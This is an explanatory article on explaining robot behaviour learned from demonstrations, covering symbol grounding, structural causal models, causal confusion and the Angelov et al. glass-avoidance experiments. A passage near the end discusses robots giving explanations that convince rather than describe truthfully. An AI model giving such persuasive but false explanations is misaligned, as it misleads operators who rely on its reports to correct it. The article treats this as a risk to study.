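# Explaining learned robot behaviour through causal links between the symbols of a task

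## What is there to explain when a robot learns from demonstrations?

In learning from demonstration, a person performs examples of a task and the robot's software generalises from them, without anyone programming the motions. For example, a person might grip a robot arm that is holding a pepper shaker and guide it across a cluttered kitchen table to the salt shaker at the other end. Guiding the arm by hand like this is called kinesthetic teaching. The person repeats the task on other tables, where the plates, cutlery and glasses are in different places, always keeping the arm well away from the glasses. The person never mentions the glasses and may not notice the habit, but after training the robot keeps away from them too.

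The pepper shaker example comes from *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2019), the Edinburgh paper that began a line of research on such unstated preferences. Researchers in this line look for human-readable features of a task, such as the presence of a glass, and test which of them cause the robot's behaviour to change.

A robot's operator is the person who teaches, supervises or corrects it, and is usually not a robotics expert. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) sets out a study for people who look after older adults, from nurses to neighbours, none with a background in robotics or computer science. Over three visits to a home, they teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms, choosing the tasks themselves on the last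 visit. Such operators can see that an arm has come too close to a glass, but they cannot inspect a neural network to find out why.

The task specification is the set of conditions that the operator wants the robot's behaviour to meet, whether the operator states them or only implies them by demonstrating. For the pepper shaker, these are "end up next to the salt" and "stay clear of glasses". Angelov and colleagues attribute the unstated conditions mostly to biases that people carry over from other tasks. They also point out that a person who demonstrates a movement rarely means that one path alone. The path stands for a set of paths with something in common, and the specification determines which paths are in the set and therefore valid for that user. A more cautious user might reject a path that clears every glass but passes over a plate, so whether a path is valid depends on whose specification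 is used.

Knowing whether a task has been done correctly is different from being able to do it. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) observes that human apprentices can tell whether a job has come out right long before they can do it well themselves, and gives this as a reason to learn the specification separately from the skill.

"Stay clear of glasses" contains symbols, which are discrete, human-readable features of the task. A symbol can name a kind of object ("glass"), a relation ("left of") or a manner of moving ("soft"). The robot has only camera pixels and joint angles, and linking a symbol to the sensor readings or motions it refers to is called grounding. Stevan Harnad named the problem in a 1990 paper, where he questioned whether symbols carry any meaning on their own. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence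 Systems* (2026), the meaning of many words lies in experience of the world. Grounding can also differ between people. In *Grounding Symbols in Multi-Modal Instructions*, Hristov, Penkov and colleagues (2017) combined spoken instructions, a camera view of the table and a record of where the user was looking to learn what each user meant by words for colours and shapes.

### Why a policy does not reveal the specification

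Training usually produces a policy, which *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) defines as a mapping π: S → A that prescribes an action for every state. For the pepper shaker, the policy takes the camera image and the arm's position and outputs the next small movement. It has no entry for glasses. The robot steers around them because of many weights acting together, and a person can only watch it do so.

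Watching a robot leaves open which rule it has learned. An arm that avoids every glass in the demonstrations may be following a rule about glasses, tall objects, shiny objects, or a patch of table where a glass stood each time. These rules all produce the same movements on the demonstrated tables, but no longer do so on a table with a steel jug.

The demonstrations themselves can be ambiguous too. In an example from Merker and colleagues, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The cup stays upright throughout, but its distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. Perhaps the person does not care about the laptop, or perhaps keeping the cup upright took all their attention. The paper's model of the teacher, with its letters changed here, makes the probability of a demonstration τ proportional to

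exp( Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(τ) )

where fᵢ(τ) measures feature i along the path (closeness to the laptop, say), wᵢ is how much that feature matters to the person, and aᵢ is how consistently the person attended to it while demonstrating. Only the product aᵢwᵢ affects the probability. If aᵢ is near zero, every value of wᵢ fits the data equally well, and collecting more demonstrations of the same inattentive kind does not help.

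A robot that learned from rewards is no easier to question. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) notes that such a robot can only explain that its action should maximise the cumulative reward. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot set off for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If asked why, the robot could usefully reply that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning. This reply gives a fact about the world on which the action depended, and implies that the robot would otherwise have gone to the refrigerator.

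### Generative models and latent spaces

The simplest way to train a policy is regression, which adjusts the network to bring its output as close as possible, on average, to the teacher's actions. Closeness is usually measured by the mean squared error, E‖π(o) − a‖², where o is the observation and a is the demonstrated action. The output that minimises this error is the mean of the demonstrated actions.

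Suppose a glass stands in the middle of the table, and the teacher passes 20 centimetres to the left of it in half the demonstrations and 20 centimetres to the right in the other half. A network that always goes left matches half the demonstrations and is 40 centimetres off in the rest, an average squared error of 800. A network that steers straight at the glass is 20 centimetres off every time, an average of 400. Minimising squared error therefore produces a path through the glass, which the teacher never demonstrated. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in mobile robots that have to go around an obstacle.

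A generative model avoids this problem by representing a distribution over behaviours and sampling from it. Here the distribution has two peaks, one on each side of the glass, and a sample falls near one of them. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, distinguish discriminative models, which learn to predict one variable from others, from generative models, which learn the joint distribution of all the variables. Many recent robot policies are generative, including large vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. *MARS Policy* (2026) points out that real choices, which call for several peaks, arise at only a few moments in a task, and that a single action is enough the rest of the time.

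Researchers dispute how much the averaging problem matters in practice. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) argue that it does not explain why generative policies succeed on common benchmarks. They credit computing an action in several supervised steps, with some noise during training. They also observe that a controller needs only one action that works. That is fair for control, but an explanation must also cover which paths the operator would accept and why the others are unacceptable. A model that has merged the two routes past the glass has lost that information.

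Such models rarely work directly on raw images. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, although the tables may differ only in where a few objects stand. A latent space is a much smaller set of internal coordinates in which a model represents each scene or motion as a point.

An autoencoder learns these coordinates with two neural networks. The encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the code. Training adjusts both networks until the reconstruction resembles the original. This works for compression, but *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the training does not prevent the codes from forming isolated clusters with large empty regions between them. A point from an empty region may decode to an image that doesn't look like a table.

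The variational autoencoder deals with the empty regions by giving each image a small cloud of codes instead of a single point. For every coordinate the encoder puts out a mean and a spread, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from a point drawn at random within the cloud. Training also penalises clouds that stray from one shared bell-shaped distribution around zero. The quantity to minimise is

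reconstruction error + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

where q(z|x) is the cloud for image x, p(z) is the shared distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud departs from it. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The two terms pull against each other. With the penalty alone, every image would get the same cloud and the codes would carry no information, and with the reconstruction error alone the isolated clusters would come back. A good balance gives a space in which neighbouring points decode to similar scenes. To generate a new scene, one draws a point from p(z) and decodes it.

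None of this makes the coordinates readable, since one of them may mix the position of a glass with the colour of the tablecloth. Disentanglement means arranging the space so that each coordinate carries one independent factor, such as the glass's position from left to right. Adjusting β is one way to encourage this, but somebody still has to work out what each coordinate stands for and name it. Angelov and colleagues also acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which is that the factors that vary across images may not be the ones a person uses to choose a path.

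### Scene, path and validity as a causal model

To say that the glass is the reason for the detour is to make a causal claim, and a structural causal model gives such claims an exact meaning. It is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise, the influences from outside the model. The pepper shaker task needs three:

- scene := N₁
- path := f(scene, N₂)
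- validity := g(scene, path, N₃)

The sign := means that causation runs from right to left. The scene helps determine the path, but changing the path does not rearrange the table. The teacher's specification is part of g, the function that determines whether a given path across a given table is valid. With several teachers, the specification becomes a fourth variable with its own arrow into validity, which is how Angelov and colleagues draw it. "Glass" belongs to the specification exactly when g depends on the presence of a glass.

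Demonstrations alone can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the tables have a glass on the left, and the left route is shorter. On tables without the glass, the teacher goes left nine times in ten. On tables with it, the teacher goes right nine times in ten and left once, as an example of what not to do. A path is invalid only if it goes left on a table with the glass, so 90% of the demonstrated left paths are valid. But if the robot goes left on every table, only 50% of its paths are valid. The demonstrated left paths look safe because the teacher checked for the glass before choosing them.

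Sending the arm left on every table is an intervention, written do(path := left). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an intervention as replacing a variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. In its invented medical example, observation and intervention lead to opposite conclusions about a drug. Patients who take the drug survive more often than those who do not, 74% against 32%, because people with a natural resistance to the disease tend to show the symptom that leads doctors to prescribe it. But if everybody took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would.

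A counterfactual is about a particular case that has already happened. Suppose the arm went left past a glass and the operator rejected the path. Would the operator have accepted it without the glass? To find out, we keep the noise at values consistent with what happened, remove the glass and work out validity again. By the middle equation, removing the glass can also change the path, so we must hold the path fixed as well if the question is about that same path. In this example the operator would have accepted it, so the glass was the reason for the rejection.

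Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, arranged the three kinds of question in a hierarchy called the ladder of causation.

| Level | Activity | What it estimates | What an operator might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | Pr(right, given a glass) | "When there is a glass on the left, does the arm usually go right?" |
| Intervention | Doing | Pr(right, given do(glass)) | "If I put a glass on the left, will the arm go right?" |
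| Counterfactual | Imagining | Pr(left had there been no glass, given a glass and a right path) | "It went right just now. Would it have gone left without the glass?" |

Questions about association and intervention sound almost alike, and on some sets of tables they have the same answer. The answers differ if, say, every glass in the demonstrations stood next to a plate and the robot was avoiding the plate. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about interventions usually concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern something that has already happened. "Why did you do this instead of that?" is a counterfactual question, and *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) classes it as one when adapting Pearl's levels to robots.

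Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all causal models, data from one level are not enough to answer questions on the levels above it. Different processes can generate the same data, so a generative model may learn the wrong one, and with it the wrong causal relations. This qualifies Kingma and Welling's claim that generative modelling is attractive partly because a data-generating process naturally expresses causal relations. More demonstrations do not remove the difficulty. Someone has to change the table and see what happens, or supply assumptions about which variable affects which.

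It is easy to change the table but hard to get a person to judge paths across thousands of altered tables. *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2020) gives this as the reason for experimenting not on the teacher but on a surrogate model, which is trained to predict the teacher's judgements. An operator can learn about the teacher from this model only to the extent that it has learned those judgements correctly.

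## Why explain with causes, and why in symbols?

Many things caused the robot arm to swing to the right of the glass, including the glass itself, the position of the salt, the teacher's habits and the motor in the shoulder joint. An operator who asks why the arm went right wants to hear about only one or two of these causes. Philosophers and psychologists were studying how people choose which causes to mention long before the question came up for robots.

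The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), argued that explaining an event means giving someone information about its causal history, which consists of the events it depended on, the events those depended on, and so on. In his example, a car crash involves an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. If any one of these had been absent, the crash would not have happened or would have been much less likely. The history also includes more distant causes, such as the driver's bad upbringing and the birth of his grandmother. One person may call the tyre "the cause" and another the drink without disagreeing about what happened, because each picks the part that matters for some purpose. A robot operator's purpose is usually to decide what to move or correct.

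Information about a causal history can also be negative. Telling an operator who suspected the napkin that it played no part helps explain what happened.

Lewis lists seven ways in which an explanation can be unsatisfactory. For example, it can be false, give too little information, or bury the answer in more detail than the listener can take in. It can also be true only by luck, when the explainer had no good reason to believe it. If a robot blamed the glass merely because people tend to avoid glasses, its explanation would have this fault even if it were correct.

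### Why this and not that?

Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He went to Melbourne because Monash University invited him. He also likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. That was one of the causes of his visit, but it doesn't answer the question, because it would equally have been a cause of his visiting any of the other cities.

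Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey whose journal version appeared in 2019, found the same pattern across philosophy and psychology. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they mention only the first. Miller uses the terms "fact" for what happened and "foil" for the alternative that the questioner had in mind. "Why did the arm go right?" could have at least three foils:

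- Rather than left? Because a glass stood on the left.
- Rather than stopping? Because the salt was still ahead.
- Rather than over the top of the glass? Because the teacher kept the arm at one height in every demonstration.

Each answer is true, and each would be useless to someone who had a different foil in mind.

A contrastive explanation connects a different situation to a different outcome, as in "without the glass, the arm would have gone left." The foil is the different outcome, in this case the arm going left. The counterfactuals used to establish causes concern the different situation, which here is the same table without the glass.

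*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts whether causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks older theories could account for this even if they were. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations for AI, because they deal with a single case and are easier to produce than an account of a whole model. Miller points out a further practical benefit, which is that a foil shows which part of the robot's behaviour the operator doesn't understand. But people often leave the foil unstated, so the robot has to ask or guess.

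Miller also found that people select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, and that their selection is biased. People find causes more satisfying than statistics, he reports, so "the arm goes right on 90% of such tables" leaves them wanting to know why. He also found that explanation is social, because the explainer fits it to what the listener seems to believe already. In Sakai and Nagai's example, an adult told to open a front door needs no further explanation, but a toddler whose parents have always opened it may need to be told about the key.

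Sakai and Nagai turn this last point into a definition. The robot estimates how the user pictures the situation and what plan the user therefore expects. An explanation is the information that, added to the user's picture, would lead the user to expect the robot's actual plan. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a doctoral summary presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, reduces the requirements for an explanation to two. The first is causality, which means selecting and presenting causes in response to a why-question. The second is conversationality, which means following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative talk by being concise, reliable, relevant and understandable.

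Montese also wants explanations to mention purposes, since people usually explain each other's deliberate actions by intentions. Her method infers a self-driving car's intentions from its observed behaviour. The strength of an intention is the probability that the car will reach a desired situation and take the desired action there. She acknowledges that this probability reflects both how much the car's choices favour the outcome and how easy the surroundings make it. For example, a car on a road that leads to only one place would appear to have a strong intention to go there. For a learned policy, "the arm went right because of the glass" is therefore a safer claim than "the arm went right in order to protect the glass".

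### Explaining to engineers and to operators

Sakai and Nagai distinguish data-driven from goal-driven explainability. Data-driven methods show which parts of the input led a model to its output, and mainly help experts with debugging. Goal-driven explainability, which they equate with communication, is for someone who shares a space with the robot and wants to understand its actions. In their example, people accept joint pain as the basis for a diagnosis of influenza because it agrees with their own judgement, but they would not accept a scraped knee, even if the model had relied on it.

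This example shows why data-driven output can sound absurd to a non-expert, but the output may still be useful to them. An operator whose robot relies on the equivalent of a scraped knee needs to know that, because somebody has to correct the robot. Operators who teach robots do some debugging themselves, and explanations that always match their expectations can't help them do it.

*The structure and function of explanations* (2006), by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, reviews evidence on how explanations guide expectations about new cases. In one experiment, by Bob Rehder, participants learned that an imaginary kind of ant had a certain property, and judged whether other ants would have it too. Without an explanation, they went by overall similarity. When they were told that one feature caused the property, they went by that feature, and similarity hardly mattered. Lombrozo's later review,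 *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, concludes that explaining helps people predict and control events indirectly, by helping them find theories that work.

An operator who hears "because of the glass" will expect the arm to avoid glasses on tables that look nothing like the first. If the real cause was something else, the operator will be wrong about all those tables.

### Glasses and napkins

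In an invented example, a teacher demonstrates the pepper shaker task on 40 tables. On 20 of them, a glass stands by the shortest route with a napkin beside it. The other 20 have neither. The teacher swings out by 20 centimetres to avoid the glass and ignores the napkin. But because the two always appear together, the napkin predicts the detour in the data exactly as well as the glass does.

Suppose that the robot learns a rule of the form

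detour = a·G + b·N

where G is 1 if there is a glass and 0 if not, and N does the same for the napkin. On the demonstrated tables G and N are always equal, so any a and b that add up to 20 fit perfectly. The pair could be 20 and 0, or 0 and 20, or 10 and 10, or even 30 and −10. A more flexible model could also learn to make the detour only when both objects are there. This table gives the detour in centimetres under four of the possible rules:

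| Rule | Both objects | Neither | Glass alone | Napkin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid glasses | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Avoid napkins | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Half for each | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Only if both are there | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The demonstrations cover only "both objects" and "neither", where the rules agree. To tell the rules apart, someone has to put out one object without the other. A table with only a napkin is not enough, because the first and last rules both give 0 there. Adding a table with only a glass separates all four.

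The difference matters when someone clears away the napkins, because the second and fourth rules then no longer make the arm detour for the glass.

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, prove a general version of this for linear models, with the example of a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. If W* holds the teacher's true weights and V is any change of weights that doesn't affect the model's output on the demonstrated scenes, then W* + V fits the demonstrations as well as W* does. In the napkin example, V adds some amount to a and subtracts the same amount from b. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. The paper states the result for any correlation between inputs, but it holds only when the inputs are exactly linearly dependent. A single demonstration with a glass and no napkin would determine both weights in the formula above, though a large neural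 network might fit that one table as an exception and keep the wrong rule elsewhere.

Real robots make this kind of mistake. In an experiment in *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, sometimes with another book stacked on top. When the background was white, the arm often pulled the book out horizontally even if this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of attempts. A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trained classifiers to tell failed attempts from successful ones, and appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the arm failed. *CUPID* instead traced them to demonstrations that combined horizontal pulling with a white background. After the researchers filtered the demonstrations accordingly, the success rate rose to 84%. Filtering changes more than one thing about the data, so the rise is not a clean test of the diagnosis.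 But the example does show why a causal diagnosis is useful, because someone who blamed the stacked book would have changed the wrong demonstrations.

Larger models and more data have not removed the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists cases across imitation learning, where researchers call it causal confusion. A driving policy that receives the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. General-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Some researchers deny that the problem is causal and attribute it to feedback, in which a robot's own actions take it into situations the teacher never demonstrated. The paper calls the problem a persistent hazard under either explanation, and notes that each case has so far needed its own fix or the burdensome step of asking the expert again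 during operation.

### Why "glass" and not a pixel or a weight

Suppose that the tests have picked out the glass. The robot could still present this to the operator in several ways.

A saliency map colours the parts of the camera image that most influenced the output. If the glass and the napkin are side by side, a single coloured patch could cover both. Even a patch on the glass alone doesn't show which of the glass's features mattered. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) class saliency maps with recorded motions as raw data that people have to interpret for themselves. They argue, in a position paper and without measurements, that communicating only in this way puts an intolerable load on people in complex tasks.

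Learned reward weights, which are numbers for how much each feature matters, are easier to read when the features have names. An operator can make sense of a large weight on closeness to glasses. But the number may mean little. Dai and colleagues solve for the weights with the pseudo-inverse, a standard method that chooses the smallest weights that fit. Applied to the 40 tables, it gives 10 for the glass and 10 for the napkin. An operator would conclude that the teacher cared equally about both, but the method splits the weight evenly because the data do not show how much each one mattered. Angelov and colleagues question more broadly whether anyone can reconstruct the reward behind an expert's demonstrations, or even approximate it well enough.

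A list of low-level actions has the opposite weakness. A log of every motor command is accurate and complete, but the operator has to find the relevant part. Miller calls such output causal attribution and argues that giving someone a chain of causes is not yet an explanation. Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights*, recommend that robots mention only the actions that directly brought about the outcome. They draw on psychological research on imitation, including a study in which infants copied an action only if the next one depended on it. One of their robots explained a detour by saying that it had not gone straight to the table because there was something on the floor. That answer gives a foil and a single cause in everyday words.

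An operator can do more with a word like "glass" than understand it:

- Check it, by putting a glass on the table and watching the arm.
- Contest it: "No, I meant anything that breaks."
- Reuse it in another task: "Stay away from glasses when you wipe the table too."

Kambhampati and colleagues stress that the same vocabulary serves for both explanations and advice. Without it, the operator could still teach the robot by repeatedly choosing the better of two motions, but they consider this cumbersome for a rule that a person could state in a sentence. They accept that a neural network can compute without symbols, as long as something translates between it and the operator.

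Dai and colleagues ask the teacher for the symbols. Before demonstrating, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, which took users less than 15 seconds in a coffee-making task. The teacher can also name objects aloud while demonstrating. The software locates these objects in the camera images and masks everything else during the first phase of training, so that the robot can't learn to rely on the bowl instead of the cup. This works for reasons the teacher can name, but a teacher who avoids glasses without noticing would not think to mark one. Angelov and colleagues started from such unnoticed habits.

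### What can go wrong

The vocabulary may lack a symbol for the real cause. Suppose the robot has learned to avoid napkins, but its list of symbols contains only "glass", "plate" and "cutlery". If the tester always removes a glass together with its napkin, the detour disappears and the glass appears to be the cause. Angelov and colleagues accept that people can examine a causal model only through the limited set of symbols they understand. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a system may settle on a hypothesis that uses its existing words when it needs a new word. In one of their projects, the system can detect a gap in its vocabulary when it finds no explanation at all, but that would not help here because the glass already seems to explain the detour.

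The link between word and image can also fail. A glass detector that misses tumblers would make a correct rule about glasses look unreliable. And if robots come to outperform people at a task, human vocabulary may lack the concepts to explain how. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the robot would then have to teach people those concepts.

Short explanations can mislead people. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016) reports that people favour simple and broad explanations, and that this preference affects what they infer. If the arm avoids only glasses taller than the pepper shaker, "it avoids glasses" is simple, broad and nearly right, but it will mislead an operator who puts down a shot glass. The paper also reports that people judge explanations against what they already believe, so an explanation built on a false belief can keep that belief going.

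The most serious risk is that a robot learns to say what convinces people, or its designers decide that it should, whether or not it is true. Miller distinguishes explanations from justifications, which give reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. He also notes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may build trust better than the true one. Sakai and Nagai observe that people tend to believe robots do not lie, which makes a convincing falsehood more dangerous.

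Lewis would reject this trade, because he thinks telling people what they hope to hear has no merit to weigh against the falsehood. He is clearly right when an operator has to correct the robot. If the arm is avoiding napkins but the robot's explanation names the glass because that sounds sensible, the operator will approve the rule and clear the napkins, then lose the glass because the arm never learned to avoid it.

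Truth alone is not enough, however, since the complete motor log is also true. Some of the requirements conflict, because a shorter explanation leaves out causes and a familiar word may fit the robot's behaviour only roughly. Whether operators do better with such explanations is a matter for experiments. Taken together, the theories and objections suggest five criteria for judging an explanation of a robot's behaviour:

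- Faithful: changing the feature it names, and nothing else, changes the behaviour.
- Contrastive: it accounts for the difference between what the robot did and what the operator had in mind instead.
- Selective: it omits what the operator knows or doesn't need, but nothing that would alter the operator's next decision.
- In the operator's vocabulary: the operator knows its symbols and would apply them to the same things as the robot does.
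- Useful for prediction or correction: with its help, the operator can tell what the robot will do on a new table, or can get it to do something else.

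## How can causal links be read out of a learned model?

Angelov and colleagues train a neural network to predict a teacher's judgements, then experiment on this surrogate to find out whether the teacher cares about glasses. They paste a glass into the picture of a table and check whether the network now classifies fewer paths as valid. If it does, glasses have a causal effect on the network's output, but extending that conclusion to the teacher requires further argument.

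### Good and bad demonstrations

The experiment uses the pepper shaker task. Seen from above, the arm starts at the bottom left of the table and has to reach the top right, past cutlery, plates, bowls and glasses in random positions. The researchers assigned each demonstrator to one of three user types:

- Careful: stay away from every object.
- Normal: stay away from glasses only.
- Aggressive: avoid nothing and take the shortest path.

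Because the researchers assigned these preferences, they knew what a correct explanation would be for each type. However, someone who has been told to avoid glasses is not showing an unnoticed habit, and such habits were the original reason for the work.

Each type of demonstrator contributed 200 paths, 10 for each of 20 tables. Demonstrators had to include paths that broke their own rules, and every path was labelled 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. The invalid paths are essential because a classifier trained only on valid ones could classify them all correctly by always outputting 1. A needlessly long path seems to be the only bad example an aggressive demonstrator could have offered. The researchers prepared another 20 tables for testing, with items that had not appeared in training.

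These are small numbers for a neural network. An earlier workshop paper, *Learning from demonstration of trajectory preferences through causal modeling and inference* (Angelov and Ramamoorthy, 2018), used 1,000 tables with 10 paths each. The teacher was a computer program with preferences written in as rules, not a person, and the tables held one or two objects, either knives or plates.

### From a picture and a path to 17 numbers

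The robot sees each table as a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, and an encoder reduces the picture's 30,000 numbers to 15. Nobody decides in advance what any of the 15 numbers stands for. The encoder has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture to detect local shapes, followed by a layer that combines the results.

The path needs only two numbers. The demonstrators moved the arm in a flat plane above the table, so its height carries no information, and all the paths share the same start A and end B. Angelov and colleagues describe what remains with a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that a designer shapes by dragging a control point. With one control point θ, the curve is

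path(t) = (1 − t)² A + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² B

where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The control point pulls the curve towards itself, but the curve doesn't normally pass through it. Halfway along, at t = ½, the arm is at ¼A + ½θ + ¼B.

Suppose A is the corner (0, 0) and B the corner (100, 100). If θ is in the middle of the table, at (50, 50), the path is a straight line. Moving θ to the top left corner, (0, 100), bends the path so that its midpoint lies at (25, 75). With θ at the bottom right, the path bends equally far the other way.

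Every path the model can represent is therefore a point on a flat map, located by the two coordinates of θ. One can pick points at random, use the classifier to check whether each path is valid, and colour the points accordingly, so that the valid paths show up as regions. In the workshop paper, Angelov and Ramamoorthy did this with 400 random paths across a table with a knife and a plate, and found two separate valid regions. They describe the paths in one as going above the knife to stay away from it and those in the other as going below the plate. Drawing a point from either region gives a usable path.

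In the 2019 maps, a region can be valid for one user type and invalid for another. The valid regions also overlap, because a path that avoids every object also avoids every glass. A robot that doesn't know its user's type could pick a path from the overlap.

This simplicity limits the model. A curve with one control point bends in only one direction, so it cannot pass to the left of one glass and then to the right of the next. On a crowded table, a careful person might find a path that the model cannot express.

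### Training on three errors at once

The classifier takes the 15 numbers for the table and the 2 for the path, and passes them through three layers. It puts out a number C between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the path is valid for the given user type. A decoder also rebuilds the picture from the 15 numbers, as in any variational autoencoder. Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and classifier together to minimise

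α · reconstruction error + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) + γ · classification error

Keeping the reconstruction error small requires the encoder to record what is on the table, including objects that make no difference to the current user. Training on the labels alone would not require this.

Angelov and colleagues adjust β, the weight of the KL term, to encourage disentanglement. Their causal tests change the image rather than editing any coordinate directly, so they do not rely on this disentanglement.

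The classification error is the binary cross-entropy,

−[ v log C + (1 − v) log(1 − C) ]

where v is the label. For a valid path v is 1, so only −log C remains. This is about 0.1 if the classifier puts out 0.9, about 0.7 if it puts out 0.5, and 2.3 if it puts out 0.1. The error rises steeply when the classifier is confident and wrong. For an invalid path, v is 0 and the same thing happens in reverse.

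Training passes this third error back through the 15 numbers to the encoder, so it affects the encoder as well as the classifier. If the encoder makes a glass and a bowl look alike, the classifier will make mistakes for normal users, and training will push the encoder to separate the two objects. Angelov and colleagues hypothesise that this is why training everything together should help.

They chose the three weights by trial so that no single term would dominate. In the workshop paper, they used α = 1, β = 10 and γ = 10,000,000. Part of the gap between γ and the other weights probably arises because the reconstruction error adds up mistakes over thousands of pixels, whereas the classification error concerns a single yes or no.

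### Two causal tests

The trained network serves as the equation for validity in a structural causal model, with the table, the path and the user type as its inputs. An experimenter can set any of these inputs directly and recompute the output.

The first test changes the user type and keeps everything else. In symbols, it asks whether

E[ validity | x ] ≠ E[ validity | x; do(type := s) ]

where x is the observed situation and E stands for an average, in this case the share of random paths that are valid. The answer is yes. The average is 0.43 for the careful type, 0.62 for the normal type and 1.00 for the aggressive type. This may seem too obvious to need testing, since the three groups followed different instructions. But a network can fail to learn such differences and settle on a compromise, in which case the three averages would have been about the same.

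The second test keeps the type and changes the table:

1. Take a picture of a table and compute the average validity of random paths across it.
2. Paste an object of one kind, such as a plate, into the picture at a random position.
3. Run the new picture through the encoder to get a new set of 15 numbers.
4. Compute the average validity of random paths again.

The object has a causal effect for that user type if

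E[ validity | x ] ≠ E[ validity | x; do(scene := scene with the object) ]

Angelov and colleagues repeat this for all four kinds of object and all three user types. The test needs a list of kinds to try, and they assume that the robot already has a detector for them. In the 2020 extension, they explain that they only add objects because they had no realistic way to remove one from a picture. Pasting is simple, and the random position has the advantage that a glass does not come with a napkin.

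Angelov and Ramamoorthy had tried a simpler version on their rule-based teacher, whose preferences they knew exactly. With a single object on the table, 24% of random paths were valid if the object was a knife and 43% if it was a plate. This order matches the program's rules, which kept paths well away from knives but allowed them close to plates. They also checked that both the path and the scene affect validity. Over 100,000 random points in the latent space, the average validity was 0.26. It fell to 0.20 when they set the path from outside and rose to 0.34 when they set the scene.

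This table gives the 2019 results, with human demonstrators, as the percentage of random paths that the network classified as valid:

| User type | Nothing added | Glass added | Bowl added | Plate added | Cutlery added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 43% | 30% | 27% | 28% | 31% |
| Normal | 62% | 48% | 62% | 63% | 62% |
| Aggressive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### From a row of figures to a sentence

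The normal row is the easiest to read. The network classifies 62 of 100 random paths as valid. Adding a bowl, a plate or cutlery leaves the number at 62 or 63, but adding a glass reduces it to 48. Only the glass makes a difference, so the rule should mention only the glass. It should tell the robot to avoid glasses because they reduce the number of valid paths; if they increased it, the rule should tell the robot to seek them out. Angelov and colleagues word the rule as "look out for glass-like objects".

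The same row also supports a negative statement, that bowls, plates and cutlery don't matter to this user.

In the careful row, the number of valid paths drops from 43 in 100 to between 27 and 31 for each of the four objects. Listing all four would be accurate but clumsy, so the rule becomes "steer away from any objects on the table". This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the researchers tested only four kinds of object and the rule also covers others, such as napkins and candles.

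The drop in valid paths reflects an object's size and position as well as the user's concern. A wider object blocks more paths, and an object that lands in a corner blocks hardly any. In the careful row, a bowl removes 16 valid paths in 100 and a glass removes 13, but this does not show that careful users worry more about bowls. The figures for the glass fit this reading, since it removes 13 paths in 100 for the careful type and 14 for the normal type. It seems to block about the same part of the table for both.

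For the aggressive user, no object on the list changes the result. Angelov and colleagues conclude that this model does not react to the scene. For an operator, this means "it doesn't matter what is on the table". That is correct for objects, but the aggressive demonstrators were also supposed to take the shortest path, and the network classifies every path as valid, however long. The explanation omits this preference for short paths, and no test of the listed symbols could have recovered it, because they are all objects and none represents length.

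The researchers wrote the sentences themselves. The method produces the figures, and a person decides which changes are large enough to count and how to word them. A simple template could write the sentences for a table like this one. It would put "avoid" before a list of the symbols that lower validity, and replace the list with "any object" if it includes everything.

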